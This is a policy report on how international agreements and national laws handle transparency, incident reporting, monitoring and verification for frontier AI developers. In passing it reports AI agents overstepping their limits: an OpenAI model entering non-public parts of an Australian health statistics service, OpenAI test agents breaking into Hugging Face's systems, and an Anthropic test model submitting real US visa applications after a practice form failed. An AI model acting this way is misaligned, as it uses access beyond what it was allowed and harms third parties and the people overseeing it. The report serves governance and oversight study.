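# Monitoring and Reporting Mechanisms for Advanced AI Developers in International Agreements

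## Frontier developers and the agreements that cover them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Since 2023, governments have produced a series of international texts about these companies, very few of which have any legal force. The details vary, but governments repeatedly ask developers to publish how they manage dangerous capabilities, notify authorities of serious incidents, allow outside testing, and accept some check on whether they keep their commitments.

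Diplomatic interest in AI rose steeply in 2026. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the United Nations General Assembly's main debate that September, up from five delegations' speeches four years earlier, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. Between 21 September and 9 November governments announced three new arrangements on frontier AI, and on 30 November Britain proposed a fourth.

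### The companies and where they sit

Most frontier developers are based in the United States or China. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are American, although Google's main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its head office in London. The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. Europe's best-known candidate for frontier status is Mistral AI, in Paris. Several of these companies, especially the Chinese ones, release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Developers cannot observe how people use these downloaded models or recall them after release.

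"Frontier" has no fixed boundary, so lawmakers who need one usually set a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took nearly four times that. Such a threshold is easy to apply, but training compute is a weak indicator of what a model can do. As training methods improve, models below the threshold catch up with older ones above it.

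The international texts mostly set no numerical threshold. The Paris Declaration of November 2026, in the version that the Dutch government published (Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026)), lists commitments for "developers of frontier models" but does not define the term. In practice, each company decides for itself whether the description fits. Some of the companies that signed in Paris are not frontier developers in the sense used here. Synthesia makes video avatars, Black Forest Labs makes image generators, and Hugging Face is mainly a platform where others share models.

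### Why a government might need information from a company abroad

According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese disclosed on 23 September 2026 that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a government database of health statistics. (An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps.) EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports OpenAI's account that one of its models entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June. The company reported no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients or clients.

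Australian officials can work out from their own servers which files the model opened, but not what instructions it had, which other systems it tried, or whether the company has since corrected the fault. The evidence on those points is in the records of OpenAI, an American company.

A related difficulty is that developers may have no record of attacks that people carry out with AI. After a recent attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that its speed and nature suggested AI tools had enabled it, though investigators were still at work (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). If the attacker used a developer's online service, that developer may hold logs that identify the account and show what the model did. If the attacker ran an open-weight model on private machines, no developer holds such logs, and a foreign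 company could at most share what it knows about its model's capabilities.

Governments also want to know what AI developments are coming. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind over the last weekend of November and pressed both on what they were seeing in their own research. He planned to call OpenAI's chief executive in the following days. A prime minister can get answers to such questions by phone, at least from companies that want to stay on good terms with Britain. Most governments have less influence, and even Britain could not check the replies on such a call.

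Ordinary law only partly helps. A state can usually compel a company that has offices, staff or customers on its territory. The EU's AI Act relies on this power and covers any company that places a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. But the model that entered the Australian database was still in training, and rules tied to the sale of a product apply less readily to a model that is not yet on sale. A foreign government in Australia's position therefore depends on the company being willing to talk, or on the company's home government learning of the matter and passing it on. The Paris text covers both routes, since its signatories saw value in sharing timely information between companies and governments, between governments, and among AI companies.

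### Transparency, incident reporting, monitoring and verification

These four words describe different activities, and a developer can do one well while neglecting the rest. Officials and journalists often use the words loosely, sometimes as synonyms.

**Transparency** is routine disclosure to the public or to a government, whether or not anything has gone wrong. For example, a developer might release a new model with a document describing which dangerous abilities it tested for and the results.

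**Incident reporting** means notifying an authority that a particular event has happened. If OpenAI had written to the Australian government in June that a model had entered the Medicare statistics service, that letter would have been an incident report.

**Monitoring** is the ongoing observation of a developer's models and conduct, by the developer or by someone else. For example, a company might run a program that checks every action its AI agents take during training and alerts an engineer when an agent tries to leave its test environment.

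**Verification** means checking a claim with evidence that the party making the claim does not control. For example, if a developer tells a regulator that it has halted a large training run, an inspector could use the data centre's electricity records, obtained from the utility company, to check whether power use fell.

Verification differs from the other activities in who controls the evidence. Published safety documents, incident reports and internal alarm logs all come from the developer, so a reader who doubts the developer has reason to doubt them too. Independent evaluation, in which people who do not work for the developer test its model, comes closer to verification. How close depends on who chooses the version tested and how much access the testers get.

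### Treaties, declarations and pledges

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. Making one is slow because negotiators must settle a text, governments must sign it, and in most countries a parliament must approve it before the state ratifies it, formally accepting its obligations as binding. Many treaties also take effect only after a minimum number of states have ratified them. Once a treaty is in effect, a party that breaks it violates international law, and the other parties can demand that it comply. A court can hear the case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. Companies are not parties to treaties, so a treaty applies to them through the laws that states pass to carry it out.

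In a political declaration, leaders state what they intend to do or what they think others should do. It doesn't need parliamentary approval, so governments can agree on one in weeks. It creates no legal duty, so a later government can drop it without breaking any law. The penalty for ignoring it is embarrassment or the loss of some goodwill.

The text of the Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026 is also informal, and its published copies do not match. A treaty, by contrast, has an authentic text, which a designated depositary keeps along with the list of parties. In the French presidency's copy, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Canadian copy, Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), omits "verification"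 from that sentence. The Canadian copy lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society organisations as signatories, while the Dutch copy lists nine governments and nine companies. A note on the Canadian page states that the declaration is open to new endorsements and that updates are under way, which probably explains why the lists differ. The note does not explain the omission of "verification", which is a contested term.

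A company pledge is a developer's promise about its own conduct. Governments may draft and announce it, as they did in Seoul in 2024, but the company remains free to reinterpret or withdraw it. Still, a developer that advertises a safety practice it does not follow takes some legal risk at home, because authorities in many countries can punish companies that mislead customers or investors. That risk comes from national consumer or securities law, not the international text.

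Some instruments combine these forms. The Paris Declaration carries the names of both heads of government and chief executives, so it is a political declaration for the governments and a pledge for the companies.

### The instruments since 2023

Accounts of frontier AI diplomacy usually start with the Bletchley Declaration of 1 November 2023, issued at an AI safety summit that Britain hosted for governments, companies and researchers at Bletchley Park. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed it. They agreed that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, through deliberate misuse or because people fail to control them, and they named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as areas of particular concern.

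The signatories were much vaguer about what to do about it. They set out to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies based on it, including more transparency from companies, better ways of measuring dangerous capabilities, and tools for safety testing. They also held that developers of frontier models bear a particularly strong responsibility for safety, and encouraged them to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and reduce dangerous capabilities. The declaration created no reporting duty, no deadline and no body to receive information. It did establish these as proper subjects for talks between governments, and it began a series of summits that continued in Seoul in 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The Paris Declaration of November 2026 came from a later meeting, separate from the 2025 Paris summit.

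The table lists the main instruments in date order. The G7 is a group of seven large advanced economies. The OECD is an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that collects data and sets policy standards. The G20 is a wider group of major economies that includes the United States and China.

| Date | Instrument | Who made or joined it | Whom it addresses | Legal force and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
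| 30 October 2023 | Hiroshima Process code of conduct | G7 leaders | Organisations developing the most advanced AI systems | Voluntary guidance |
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Governments, with expectations of developers | Political declaration |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies at launch, others later | The companies that sign | Company pledge |
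| 5 September 2024 (opening for signature) | Council of Europe convention on AI | States inside and outside the Council, and the EU | States | Treaty; needs five ratifications to take effect |
| 7 February 2025 | OECD reporting framework for the Hiroshima code | OECD, at the G7's request | Developers that follow the code | Voluntary questionnaire |
| 10 July 2025 | EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Independent experts drafted it; companies sign | Companies offering such models in the EU | Voluntary code linked to a binding law |
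| February 2026 | New Delhi summit results | More than 80 countries and international organisations; AI companies in a separate text | Governments and companies | Political declaration and company pledge |
| 21 September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission's president, at publication | Companies, governments, UN member states | Political appeal; open for endorsement |
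| 25–26 September 2026 | US–China dialogue and channel for AI incidents | United States and China | The two governments | Political understanding |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris Declaration on AI safety and security | Nine governments and nine companies, on the Dutch list | Governments and developers | Political declaration and company pledge |
| 2027 (proposal of 30 November 2026) | Manchester Compact | Britain, for its G20 presidency | Governments and developers | Proposal; nothing agreed |

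The parties to a text are not always the people it addresses. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) commits the leaders behind it to very little. It calls on companies to develop safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing", on governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and on UN members to explore creating an international institution. Although a company can require its own staff to carry out testing, only a state can make testing mandatory for the company, and the leaders did not undertake to pass such laws.

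The US–China arrangement is looser still in form, because each government announced it in its own words. A White House fact sheet released late on 25 September described a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *Urgent* (2026), a report published the next day by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, refers to AI instead of super intelligence in both places. On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

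The Manchester Compact is at an earlier stage than anything else in the table. Burnham wants agreement on human control over AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami. Britain would then take up any compact during its G20 presidency in 2027.

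### Which of the instruments bind anyone

The Council of Europe convention is the only treaty in the table. The Council is a human rights organisation, separate from the EU, and it also opened the convention to countries outside Europe. A state that has signed but not ratified must avoid undermining the convention's purpose but owes little else. It is fully bound only once it has ratified and at least five states, including at least three Council members, have done so. The duties fall on states and concern human rights, democracy and the rule of law in the use of AI generally. Governments must report to one another on how they carry out the convention. The convention does not require frontier developers to report anything to an international body, and each state has wide freedom in how it deals with private companies.

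The EU Code of Practice is voluntary, but the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models are binding. A company that signs the Code gets a recognised way to show that it meets those requirements. A company that refuses, as Meta did in 2025, must meet them by other means. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine such companies under the Act up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is the strongest power that any authority in the table has over a frontier developer, and it comes from the law of a regional bloc with a large market.

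The remaining instruments are not legally binding, but they can still be useful. The United States and China would be unlikely to ratify a treaty on AI incidents in the near future, but they could announce a channel for such incidents within days of a summit. Later lawmakers can also copy voluntary texts. Companies promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and publication became part of the EU Code a year later.

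The more ambitious voluntary promises still depend on national law for their content. In Paris, the signatories committed to "strict compliance" with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", so a developer in a country with no such standards has very little to comply with.

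## What developers publish about their safety practices

Frontier developers publish two main kinds of safety document. A safety framework describes which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a dangerous level. A model report, which many companies call a system card, describes one model and the results of testing it. The Seoul commitments of May 2024 mainly concern safety frameworks, while the G7's Hiroshima code of October 2023 calls for a report with each significant new release.

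### What the Seoul commitments require

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul agreed to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the February 2025 summit in Paris. AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents, reproduces the eight numbered clauses of the commitments in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Clauses I to V set out what the framework must contain. A company must assess the risks of its models before releasing them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples. It must describe the safeguards it will use to keep risk below those thresholds, and the steps it will take if a model reaches a threshold. If no safeguards would keep risk below the thresholds,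 the company commits not to develop or deploy the model at all. It also promises to keep improving its methods. Under clause VI, it must assign staff and resources to meeting these commitments.

OpenAI's framework sets such a threshold for biology and chemistry. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, according to the version quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before it deploys the model. If the model reaches the "Critical" level, for example by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development.

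Under Clause VII, companies promise to tell the public how they carry out the earlier clauses, with two exceptions. They may withhold information if releasing it would increase risk, or if it is commercially sensitive and releasing it would harm them out of proportion to the benefit to society. Each company weighs that balance for itself. It should still share the more detailed material with "trusted actors", including its home government or a body that the government appoints, "as appropriate".

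The signatories define a company's home government as the government of the country where it has its headquarters. OpenAI's is therefore the United States and Zhipu's is China. Australia is not OpenAI's home government, even though an OpenAI model entered its Medicare statistics service in June 2026. OpenAI could choose to treat Australian officials as trusted actors, but clause VII does not entitle them to its records.

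Under Clause VIII, companies must explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks of their models, the quality of their framework and their adherence to it. A company that involves no outsiders can satisfy this clause by saying so.

### How many companies published a framework

Developers began publishing frontier safety policies before the Seoul summit. METR dates the first to September 2023, and its first comparison, in August 2024, covered three. Most of the others appeared around the deadline, the Paris summit in February 2025. In March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve published policies, although xAI's was still a draft.

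Twelve of the twenty companies that signed had kept the promise to publish. Ten were among the sixteen original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two, Magic and NVIDIA, were among the four that joined later.

The other eight signatories had published no framework for severe risks. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR found nothing from 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, or Zhipu. METR's list from December 2025 has the same eight names. All three Chinese signatories are among the eight, though Chinese companies have made similar commitments in China.

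A published framework can lack parts that the Seoul commitments require. By METR's count, all twelve frameworks describe safeguards for deployed models and some form of accountability, and eleven cover the protection of model weights (the trained parameters) against theft. Nine contain capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Cohere's has none of these three. A framework without a capability threshold does not necessarily breach the commitments, because they also let companies define thresholds by estimated risk or by the state of their safeguards. But a framework with no conditions for halting deployment or development omits what clause IV describes.

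### The Hiroshima code and the OECD questionnaire

The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists eleven actions, three of which concern disclosure. Under action 3, developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release. The report should include details of safety evaluations, the model's capabilities and limitations, its likely effects on society, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

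Action 4 covers information that developers share with one another, with governments and with researchers, such as evaluation reports and details of dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. Developers should also share this information with public authorities "as appropriate", while protecting intellectual property. Action 5 calls on developers to disclose their company-wide policies for governing AI and managing risk.

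The G7 leaders also promised in the code to develop monitoring tools that would help organisations stay accountable. The main result is the OECD's reporting questionnaire. Its first version had 39 questions in seven sections:

1. identifying and evaluating risks
2. managing risks and securing information
3. transparency reporting on AI systems
4. governance and incident management inside the organisation
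5. labelling and tracing AI-generated content
6. research on safety and risks to society
7. benefits to people and the world

The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimates that an organisation needs three to four hours to complete the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) framework, or about five or six minutes per question, depending on how easily it can gather the information.

Any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI can submit answers if it is based in an OECD country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI, or a country that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. The OECD publishes the answers in full on its website under the organisation's name.

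Before listing a submission, OECD staff check that the organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links. They do not assess whether the answers are true, according to the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The organisation attests to their accuracy. It must complete the questionnaire again at least once a year, and the OECD may ask for more information in between.

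The OECD may remove an organisation from its list for missing the yearly update, giving false information, or acting inconsistently with its submission. The last two grounds could matter a great deal because they tie a company's conduct to its answers. But the OECD does not check the substance of submissions, so someone outside the OECD, such as a journalist or a company employee, would usually have to find the discrepancy first.

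Two studies of the first round reached compatible conclusions but emphasised different points. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* covers the first 20 submissions. In announcing the analysis in September 2025, the OECD (2025) highlighted increasingly sophisticated methods for finding and reducing risks, including adversarial testing and using AI tools to study how models behave. These findings come from the organisations' own unverified accounts, so they are better evidence of which practices the organisations consider worth reporting than of how well those practices work.

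For *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026), Bogen, Kerry and colleagues read 24 submissions, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. They found that the reporting process had practical value inside companies, partly because it made different teams coordinate. The submissions were harder for outside readers to use. They had no agreed subject or level of detail, so readers often could not compare two companies. Submissions ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of specific models, and one wrote mostly about a model.

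### What Anthropic's submission contains

Anthropic answered the questionnaire on 15 April 2025, and its submission shows how little the format required. Nearly every answer in Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) directs the reader to a section of the Transparency Hub on the company's website. The answer on how Anthropic classifies risks refers to "Risk Identification", and the answer on how it deals with vulnerabilities and incidents refers to "Post-Deployment Monitoring".

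Anthropic says in its submission that it uses incident reports to help identify risks, teaches all new staff about its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and publishes a system card or an addendum with each model release. It also says it has signed an agreement with other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability.

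The submission has no thresholds, test results or account of a decision to release or hold back a model. Asked about sharing information on incidents, Anthropic describes the Forum agreement and links to its own hub, so a reader cannot tell from the submission whether any incident has happened. Some of the missing material is in linked documents, such as the test results in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a recent model. But Anthropic controls the hub and can change it at any time. The OECD's dated copy preserves the links but not the contents of the linked pages, so it is a poor record of what the company had promised in April 2025.

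OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives far longer answers than Anthropic's. OpenAI reports that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, had access to versions of GPT-4o before its launch. It also names the government institutes and private laboratories that have tested its models. An outsider could follow up on these concrete statements, but most of the answers describe procedures. OpenAI explains that test findings can lead to retraining or extra safeguards, but gives no example of a finding that delayed a release.

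### The second version and who now takes part

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026, partly to attract smaller organisations. Respondents now state whether they develop models, build applications or deploy them, and many questions have boxes to tick.

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* includes several questions that are directly relevant to frontier developers. One is about the thresholds at which severe risks become unreasonable, and it refers to the Seoul commitments. Organisations without formal thresholds may describe their decision process instead. Another covers who has the authority to deploy a model and on what evidence. New questions cover AI agents, including whether the organisation logs their actions and can interrupt them.

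Tick boxes partly address the problem that Bogen and colleagues found, because readers can now count how many companies report using independent red-teaming. But they also make it easier for companies to answer without giving evidence. A tick beside "independent third-party red teaming" does not show who did the testing, which model they tested or what they found.

By 30 November 2026, the participation list on the OECD website showed 35 reports for the year, up from 25 in the first round. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere are among those that reported. But much of the growth comes from organisations that are not frontier AI developers. The list includes RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and a preparatory school in Korea. It includes no report from Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer in either round.

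The yearly update is also proving hard to sustain. By the end of November, nine of the 25 organisations from the first round had not reported again, and their reports were all more than a year old. In May, the OECD (2026) published a list of more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use the new version, and about 20 of them had reported by the end of November. Amazon and SoftBank had pledged but were among the nine that had not reported again. Mistral AI had also pledged but had no report on the site.

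Governments have joined more readily. The group of countries that supports the Hiroshima process had 66 members by March 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the policy research centre CAIDP. Membership does not oblige a country to make its companies report.

### Reports that go to a regulator

Under the EU Code of Practice, companies send similar documents, a framework and a model report, to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models. The framework sets out the company's general method, as under the Seoul commitments. The model report applies that method to one model, and the company must submit it before putting the model on the European market. In it, the company explains what risks it looked for, how it tested for them, what safeguards it chose and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

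The Code is also more precise about thresholds than the Seoul text. The passage METR quotes requires companies to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A company must therefore decide what it would regard as more dangerous than its current model before commercial pressure to release the next one builds up.

The public sees less of these documents than the AI Office does. Companies have to publish summaries only where that is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and they may remove sensitive material. Officials can therefore see useful details that a web page would leave out, such as weaknesses an attacker could exploit. Researchers, journalists and governments outside the EU must rely on the summaries or whatever else the company chooses to publish.

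In the Paris Declaration of November 2026, frontier developers commit to disclose their models' "capabilities, limitations, and known risks". The Government of the Netherlands' copy has no exception for commercial secrets, unlike clause VII of the Seoul commitments. It also has no deadline and does not specify who should receive the information. A developer could claim to comply by publishing the same kind of system card it already publishes.

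The declaration's signatories, both governments and companies, also make a newer promise to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. The repository could include test protocols, risk assessments and the results of stress tests. If two companies tested for the same danger in the same way and reported the results in the same form, readers could compare their models directly, which neither the safety frameworks nor the OECD questionnaire allows. The signatories have yet to agree on the format, who will run the repository and what counts as sensitive.

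### How outside reviewers rate the frameworks

The most detailed assessment so far, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), scored each of the twelve frameworks published after the Seoul summit on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

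If a company adopted the best practice that any of the twelve companies had committed to on each criterion, it would score 54%, three times the median score.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every company's best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governing decisions about risk | 20% | 75% |

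Stelling and colleagues scored documents rather than conduct, so the percentages don't measure how safe the companies are. A company that ignored its detailed framework would outscore a careful company with a brief one. The scoring also involves judgement, and all six authors worked for SaferAI, whose earlier proposal was the basis for the criteria. A developer could also object that nuclear engineers had decades of accidents and data, while frontier AI risk management is a few years old. The authors accept that this may explain some of the low scores. The combined score of 54% is harder to dismiss, because at least one competitor had already made each of the commitments behind it.

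The gap is widest in governance, where companies could adopt practices from other industries without waiting for new research. Eight of the twelve companies scored zero on having an executive responsible for risk, and seven scored zero on internal audit.

Vague wording is a more general weakness. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including pausing development. No company scored 25% or higher on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Such thresholds do little to meet the Seoul text's standard that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed them.

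Developers' policies on notifying governments also differ. Anthropic committed to notify a relevant authority if a model needed stronger protection than its basic standard. Google DeepMind was "aiming" to inform authorities if a model reached one of its critical levels and posed a material risk to public safety. Both policies depend on the company's own assessment of its model.

A later review, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), found more detail but many of the same gaps. The institute campaigns on AI risk and rates developers regularly. It reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks by July 2026, as legal deadlines in Europe and the United States approached. It still judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth", because some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear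 statement of who makes the final decision.

### Who writes, checks and changes the promises

Critics of voluntary disclosure object that developers write their own commitments, assess their own performance, and can change the commitments when they become inconvenient. The evidence supports all three claims, though not equally.

The Seoul text was designed to let developers write their own promises. There is a reasonable case for this, since in 2024 no government knew how to specify a good test for whether a model could help build a biological weapon, and the companies had most of the relevant experience. Publication also let outsiders compare the results, as Stelling and colleagues did. The drawback is that a company can choose promises it is sure to keep.

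Developers usually assess their own compliance, but G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, committed to annual external audits. Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, limited to whether the company had followed its procedures. Such a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had completed a risk assessment without judging whether its conclusion was right. None of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues examined had committed to letting outside evaluators report independently and without suppression.

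Anthropic is the clearest example of a developer rewriting its safety policy. It described the policy in force in 2025 as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 it replaced this policy with version 3.0, which dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Under the new policy, it promised to report publicly and regularly on the risks of its models.

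The argument has some force, since one company's pause does little for public safety if its rivals release equally dangerous models a few months later. But competition was no surprise in 2026. A promise to pause is useful mainly because it is supposed to hold when pausing puts the company at a disadvantage, and a company that drops it for that reason gives others reason to doubt its remaining promises. The Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework but urged it to reverse part of the change.

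It is unclear whether Anthropic broke the Seoul commitments when it dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally. Clause IV commits a company not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot keep below its thresholds. However, the introduction allows companies' approaches to "evolve" if they explain the changes publicly, as Anthropic did. The Seoul signatories did not appoint anyone to decide whether such a change is a new approach to clause IV or a departure from it.

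Anthropic's change was easy to see, but Stelling and colleagues found other revisions in which companies made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. They also found that several companies measure the risk of their models relative to what competitors have already released. Under such a rule, a competitor's release can allow a company to lower its safeguards without revising its framework.

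California and EU law now somewhat limit how freely developers can change or depart from their frameworks. Senate Bill 53, in force in California since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that makes a material change must publish its reasons within 30 days. The fines give companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vague, since a prosecutor would struggle to show that a company had violated a commitment to act "as appropriate". Under the EU Code, companies can change their frameworks but must record how and why, and the AI Office can question whether the new version still meets the AI Act.

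## What counts as a reportable incident

The EU and California rules on safety frameworks also require developers to report certain incidents, and their definitions of an incident determine which events authorities learn about. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI.

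A developer usually applies the definition before anyone outside the company knows about the event. Its staff find something odd in the logs, compare it with the legal wording and decide whether they have to report it. If they decide they don't, the authority isn't told and has no reason to question the decision. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent cases from independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that AI agents had broken into, and developers' own announcements, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules.

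### How the OECD defines incidents and hazards

The OECD's definitions, which Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out after a review of more than 30 existing frameworks, separate harm that has happened from harm that could have happened. An **AI incident** is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to at least one of four kinds of harm:

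- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

A **serious AI incident** involves a death or a grave form of one of these harms, such as a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. An **AI disaster** is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

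An **AI hazard** is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards. A serious hazard is one that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster.

These definitions are very broad. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, and a company's financial loss counts as harm to property. They also cover development, so an event can qualify before a model is released. Training a model on proprietary material, for example, could be an incident if it infringes copyright. The OECD leaves each country to choose which of these events to track, so the definitions work better as a shared vocabulary than as a reporting rule.

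### What an OECD incident report contains

The OECD followed the definitions with a standard format for reports. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) began with 88 possible criteria from four existing schemes, including the OECD's portal on product recalls and the AI Incident Database, an independent collection of cases. It kept 29 criteria, of which ten appeared in at least three of the four schemes and the other 19 filled gaps.

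Seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory. An event that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 shows what a completed entry might look like. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), a model under test was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

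| Mandatory field | Possible entry for the visa forms |
|---|---|
| Title | Test model submits real US visa applications |
| Description | The model could not load a practice form, found the live one and submitted it |
| How the AI system relates to the event | Direct cause |
| Submitter | Employee of the developer |
| Supporting material | Link to Anthropic's public account |
| Severity | Hazard |
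| Type of harm | Public interest or critical infrastructure |

The severity rating is debatable. "Hazard" fits if nobody suffered harm, but another submitter might choose "incident", arguing that false applications broke the law or wasted officials' time. The form requires a type of harm even for a hazard, so the submitter has to name one that might have followed.

The optional fields include the date, the country, the name of the AI system and the organisation that developed it. Making these optional suits a form that anyone can submit, since an injured user may not know which model a product uses. It suits frontier developers less well, because they could leave out facts they know. The options for how widely a system is deployed start at "pilot project", so a developer would have to enter a model still in training under "other".

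The format may still spread through national law. In draft guidance on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) sought to align incident monitoring with the OECD framework wherever possible. The guidance covers high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use in hiring, and leaves out the separate duty for general-purpose models.

### Incidents in the press and incidents in developers' records

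The OECD also runs the AI Incidents Monitor, a public database of cases. In March 2025 it drew them from news outlets selected partly by web traffic. Perset and colleagues planned to let people submit cases directly in the new format.

A press-based monitor can record harm that a developer doesn't know about or would rather not discuss. If a family tells a newspaper that a chatbot encouraged a relative's suicide, the case can enter the database without the company's cooperation. But the monitor depends on journalists finding the story. The first of the visa applications dates from May, and the public heard about them in October because Anthropic chose to disclose them. Changes in the monitor's totals may also reflect changes in press interest in AI as much as changes in the number of incidents.

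A developer reporting an incident can see the model's instructions, its actions and the safeguards that failed, which a journalist normally cannot. However, the developer can report only the events it has detected, and it decides whether each one fits the definition.

### The legal triggers in Europe, California and New York

The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" closely resembles the OECD's and covers only harm that has happened. As quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), it requires that an AI system directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

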